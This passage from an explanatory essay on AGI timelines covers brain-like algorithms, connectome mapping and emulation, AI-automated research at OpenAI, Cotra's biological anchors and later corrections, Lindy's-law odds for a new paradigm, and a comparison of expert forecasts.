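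The complete design that LeCun proposed in 2022 combines a world model with an actor and a critic, so it would pass Byrnes's loose test for a brain-like algorithm, although LeCun didn't derive it from neuroscience. V-JEPA 2 implements the world model and some short-range planning, enough to move a cup, but it is still far from a program that can decide for months what is worth doing.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which also raised about $1 billion. Silver wants programs to learn by reinforcement learning from their own experience instead of from human text. AlphaZero is still the most impressive example of that approach, but in most work, feedback comes far more slowly than in a board game.

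Another group makes networks much smaller. In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published a network with only 7 million weights that repeatedly revises its own answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of the puzzle test described above, better than most LLMs at the time. LLMs have since done far better, and the small network can solve only the kinds of puzzles it was trained on. The result shows that a different design can sometimes replace an enormous amount of computing power, as Byrnes's forecast requires, but not that it can do so for general intelligence.

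### Mapping a brain and simulating it

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. Researchers make one by cutting brain tissue into extremely thin slices, photographing each with an electron microscope, and tracing every fibre from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing and people correct its mistakes.

| | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 302 | about 7,000 |
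| Fruit fly, whole brain (2024) | about 139,000 | more than 50 million |
| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of cortex (2025) | part of about 200,000 cells of all kinds | about 523 million |
| Human, whole brain | about 100 billion | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |

The fly map came from FlyWire, a large collaboration led from Princeton University. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation in 2024. They gave every neuron the same simple rule for adding up its inputs, and took the connections from the map. They also used predictions of which neurons excite their neighbours and which inhibit them. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts. Experiments on living flies confirmed many of the simulation's predictions.

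This is a better result than one might expect after the long struggle with the worm. The wiring alone evidently contains a good deal of information about innate reflexes. But the connections in the simulation never change, so the simulated fly can't learn. A connectome is a snapshot of a brain after learning, and it doesn't show what made each synapse stronger or weaker.

The mouse map is more useful for studying the cortex. Researchers at the Allen Institute, Baylor College of Medicine and Princeton first recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched films, then mapped the same piece of tissue, so they can compare what a neuron responded to with what it was connected to. That comparison could help researchers work out the cortex's method, even if nobody ever simulates a whole mouse.

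A human brain has at least 190,000 times as many synapses as that cubic millimetre. The data for the mouse sample filled about 1.6 petabytes. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so at the same resolution the data would come to:

1.2 × 10⁶ × 1.6 × 10¹⁵ bytes ≈ 2 × 10²¹ bytes, or about 2 billion terabytes

Correcting the fly map took about 33 person-years. A human brain has about 720,000 times as many neurons, so correcting a human map with the same effort per neuron would take about 24 million person-years. Better software will reduce this a great deal, and researchers would probably map a mouse brain first. But even a finished human map would lack the measurements whose absence has held up work on the worm. Whole brain emulation therefore looks like the slowest of the four routes, unless AI does most of the work.

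### Getting AI to do the research

OpenAI intends to build an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that OpenAI had already reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organisation.

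In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often coding agents finish a task without help, which EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate was 79% for jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

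These rates are still too low for long projects without supervision. Suppose a project needs ten tasks in a row, each succeeds 46% of the time, and nobody corrects a failure:

0.46¹⁰ ≈ 0.0004, or about 1 in 2,400

At March's rate of 23%, the chance would have been about 1 in 2.4 million. Doubling the success rate on each task makes the whole project about a thousand times more likely to succeed, so agents could go from useless to useful at long projects quite quickly. Real agents can also notice some of their failures and try again.

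The rates apply to tasks that researchers chose to hand over, presumably because they expected agents to do them well. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

Choosing which ideas to try may be the hardest part of finding a brain-like algorithm. Byrnes expects LLMs to help with that search only in the way other research tools do. He adds in *Foom & Doom 1* that he isn't sure he would care if LLMs found the new method on their own, because he worries about what happens afterwards, but it would matter a great deal for how soon the method is found. If Byrnes is right that the method needs little computing power, automated researchers could test thousands of candidates and would need much less judgement about which ones to try. Given his own view of the hardware, this route therefore looks faster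 than he expects.

AI companies can also pay for far more attempts than neuroscientists can. The heaviest users of coding agents among OpenAI's researchers run up $23,000 a day in charges, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). At that rate, one person would use up the Gates Foundation's grant to Numenta in less than four months.

### When enough computing power arrives

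The best-known attempt to calculate a date is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, how quickly developers' computing power was growing, and when they would have enough.

Cotra based the requirement on several comparisons with biology, called anchors. For most of them, she started with the computing power of the human brain and estimated how much training a network of that size would need. That depends on how long feedback takes after each attempt. It comes within seconds when the task is finishing a sentence, but might take weeks when the task is running a project. The largest anchor counts all the computation done by animal brains during our evolution, nearly all of it in tiny worms called nematodes. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them.

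On the other side, she counted "effective compute", which grows when developers buy more chips and also when better algorithms let them do more with each chip. A simplified version of her sum shows how the date follows. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times more, 10³⁵ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year:

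years needed = log(10³⁵ ÷ 10²³) ÷ log(3.6) = 12 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 22, or about 2042

Cotra's own median was 2053, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. Tom Davidson published a later version in 2023 that let AI speed up its own development, and got 2043.

Both dates now look late because both forecasts underestimated the growth. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander reports a comparison by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. In the simplified sum, that gives:

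12 ÷ log(10.7) = 12 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 12 years, or about 2032

When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's full model, the date moved from 2043 to about 2030.

Cotra's biggest mistake was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch estimates that their efficiency tripled each year. She relied mainly on a 2020 study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, and efficiency improves faster on tasks at the edge of what AI can do. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

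Correcting that one number would have been nearly enough. Without any progress in algorithms, Cotra's 3.6 becomes about 2.8. Multiplying that by the corrected figure of 3 gives 8.4, which puts the date at 2033 in the simplified sum. The corrected figure is still uncertain. Anson Ho's central guess for software progress of all kinds is tenfold a year, which would bring the date forward to about 2028.

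Fast growth also makes the anchors less important. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a requirement ten times larger delays AGI by only about a year. Even if Cotra's requirement was a thousand times too low, AGI would arrive only about three years later. This tolerance for error is the model's best feature, provided that more effective compute does lead to AGI.

### What the anchors measured

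Yudkowsky objected to that assumption in particular. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected a new approach that would not count as an improvement in efficiency. He argued that no amount of money would have bought a working aeroplane in 1900, but people could build one by 1920. He also thought that if deep learning would take until the 2050s, researchers would find something better before then.

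In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander concludes that Cotra and Yudkowsky were each partly right. No replacement for deep learning has appeared, and progress has been smooth enough to measure, as Cotra expected. Models that reason at length, invented in 2024, did speed up progress, but Alexander doesn't consider them the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky was still closer on the date, because he had said AI would arrive sooner than Cotra thought, either through deep learning or something else.

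Cotra's starting point was an estimate that AI systems were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons between other machines and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. David Schneider-Joseph later objected, in a comment Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, that most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

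That is a serious problem for the calculation, because the model starts from the requirement with 2020's algorithms and counts the progress after that year. If the comparisons don't measure 2020's algorithms, nobody knows how much progress is left to make. Over twenty years, efficiency improves about 190-fold at Cotra's 30% a year and about 3.5 billion-fold at threefold a year. The rate of growth behind the corrected date of 2030 was measured, but the date also depends on how much progress remains, which is unknown.

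Later models avoid some of this. Epoch AI's "direct approach" estimates the requirement from how LLMs improve with scale, which is better evidence than a weak comparison with biology. Its standard settings gave a median of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. The estimate applies only if LLMs, or something that improves at the same rate, can become AGI.

### The anchor that matters to Byrnes

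One of Cotra's anchors was the computation in a single human upbringing, which she put at 10²⁴ FLOP. She multiplied this by about a thousand, because she expected machines to be less efficient, and gave the result only 5% of the weight. One reason for the low weight was that deep networks already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Another was that several companies could have afforded such a training run by 2019, and none had produced anything transformative.

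Byrnes rejects both reasons in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. A different learning algorithm would have different data needs, and companies can't run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. He also thinks the factor of a thousand counts the same inefficiency twice. By his estimate, a computer doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use 200 kilowatts, which would already make it 10,000 times less efficient than a 20-watt brain. Multiplying that power by another thousand would give 200 megawatts for one mind.

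Even with that factor, the requirement is only 10²⁷ FLOP. At the measured growth rate, effective compute would have reached it around 2024. Since AGI in Byrnes's sense didn't appear, either this anchor is far too low, as Cotra's approach suggests, or something other than computing power was missing, as Byrnes's suggests.

If Byrnes is right, the date depends on when somebody discovers the method and how long it then takes to develop. His precedent was deep learning, which went from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019 while the field developed software libraries, special chips and a trained workforce. Since much of that would carry over, he guessed that a new method might need three to six years to go from a student's rough code to an industrial system. He put the chance that the whole process, including the training runs, would take less than ten years at more than 25%. His later guess of two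 years at most starts from a more advanced stage, when the method already does something impressive.

### How long to wait for a new paradigm

Alexander has proposed a way to estimate when the discovery will come. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law: the longer something has already lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If T is the number of years since the last comparable breakthrough, then:

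chance of another within t years = t ÷ (T + t)

The transformer appeared in 2017, so in 2026 T is 9. The chance of another breakthrough that large is 3 ÷ 12 = 25% within three years and 9 ÷ 18 = 50% within nine. For a breakthrough as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, T is 16.

| Within | As large as the transformer (T = 9) | As large as deep learning (T = 16) |
|---|---|---|
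| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 10 years | 53% | 38% |
| 25 years | 74% | 61% |

The formula follows if today is equally likely to fall anywhere between the last breakthrough and the next. There is a 50% chance that we are in the second half of the wait, in which case less time remains than has passed. There is a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter, in which case the remaining time is at most a third of what has passed, or three years for T = 9.

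The rule is hard to check against history, because the obvious test can't fail. Suppose someone had used the rule in every year from 1967, when researchers first trained networks with several layers, to 2010. They would have found that the next breakthrough came within T years about half the time, as predicted. But a wait of any length would give the same result, because the breakthrough always comes within T years during the second half of the wait and never during the first.

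A proper test would include only waits that had already lasted nine years without a breakthrough, and measure how much longer each one lasted. Alexander's list has only two earlier cases. After nine years, the wait that ended in 1967 lasted at most eight more, depending on when in the 1950s it began, and the wait that ended in 2010 lasted another 34. One was shorter than the rule's median of nine more years and the other was longer, which fits the rule as well as two cases can but is almost no evidence for it.

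The rule also ignores most of the record. Its formula is the same as the one for breakthroughs that arrive at a steady but unknown average rate, when all you know is how long ago the last one was. If you know of n breakthroughs in S years, a standard extension is:

chance of another within t years = 1 − (S ÷ (S + t))ⁿ

After the first neural networks, Alexander's list has three breakthroughs at least as large as the transformer, dated 1967, 2010 and 2017. S is 69 years if we count from 1957, when Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron. The chance of another such breakthrough within five years is then 1 − (69 ÷ 74)³ ≈ 19%, about half of what the simple rule gives. The chance within 25 years is about 60%.

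A steady rate is doubtful, because far more people work on AI now than in 1967. Alexander thinks this growth, and help from AI, will bring the next breakthrough sooner than the rule predicts, so he treats the rule's answer as an upper bound on the wait. Others might expect later breakthroughs to take longer because the easiest discoveries come first. Alexander replies that growing numbers of researchers have usually made up for this, and the shorter gaps between breakthroughs since 2010 somewhat support that.

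The size of the breakthrough matters even more. If a brain-like algorithm is as large a change as the transformer, the chance of getting it within five years is 36%. If it is as large a change as neural networks themselves, T is about 69 and the chance drops to 7%. A new paradigm also might not lead to AGI. By Byrnes's account, the transformer didn't, even though it was a huge breakthrough. If only one in three such breakthroughs led to AGI, the 36% would fall to roughly 12%.

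So the rule isn't justified as a way to get precise odds, but it supports Alexander's more modest point that needing a new paradigm is no reason to assume AGI is many decades away. Most reasonable choices of T give a chance within ten years that is too large to ignore.

### Forecasts of different events

In June 2025, Byrnes forecast that the next paradigm would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between about 2030 and 2050. He defends both ends of the range in *Foom & Doom 1*. Five years might be enough because LLMs went from almost nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and a new method wouldn't have to wait for data centres to be built. He doubts it will take less than that, based on his impression of where researchers are now. He can't rule out 25 years because some problems have stayed unsolved for longer. For either value of T in the table, Alexander's rule gives about a 38% chance that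 the breakthrough will come between 5 and 25 years from now, which is lower than Byrnes's "probably" implies.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel of experts gave later dates for a different event, the point at which most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The AI would have to be for sale, cost no more than five times as much as a person, and beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks.

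The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Combining these answers gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave a median date of 2047.

The panel has tended to underestimate the pace of progress. In the same survey, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been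 slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it's hard to say by how much, because errors in forecasts about tests over 18 months don't translate directly into errors in forecasts about every office job over 25 years.

The *AI 2027* team expects much faster change. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) went further in November, predicting that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace the AI with the world's best human team.

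Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this, they calculated that AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, so the forecast depends heavily on an uncertain number.

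| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers worth more to a company than the best human team | probably 2027 |
| OpenAI | an automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (a goal) |
| Davidson's model with Crox's figures | enough effective compute for AGI | about 2030 |
| Byrnes | a new paradigm that leads to superintelligence | about 2030 to 2050 |
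| Alexander's rule, T = 9 | a breakthrough as large as the transformer | 50% by 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | most of an expert panel agrees that affordable AI beats most professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |

Some of these dates are compatible. OpenAI could have its automated researcher in 2028 while Byrnes's new paradigm was still ten years away, if automated researchers were good at improving LLMs but bad at finding replacements for them. Companies could also have enough computing power in 2030 but lack the right algorithm.

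But the panel and the *AI 2027* researchers do disagree. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The panel was asked about a similar event, and its answers imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. The difference in cost and the need for a majority to agree could explain a gap of a few years, but hardly one of more than ten.

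Byrnes disagrees with *AI 2027* for another reason, which is that he doesn't expect LLMs to become independent researchers at all. If they did so in the next year or two, his dates would probably move earlier too, because far more researchers would be looking for the method he has in mind.
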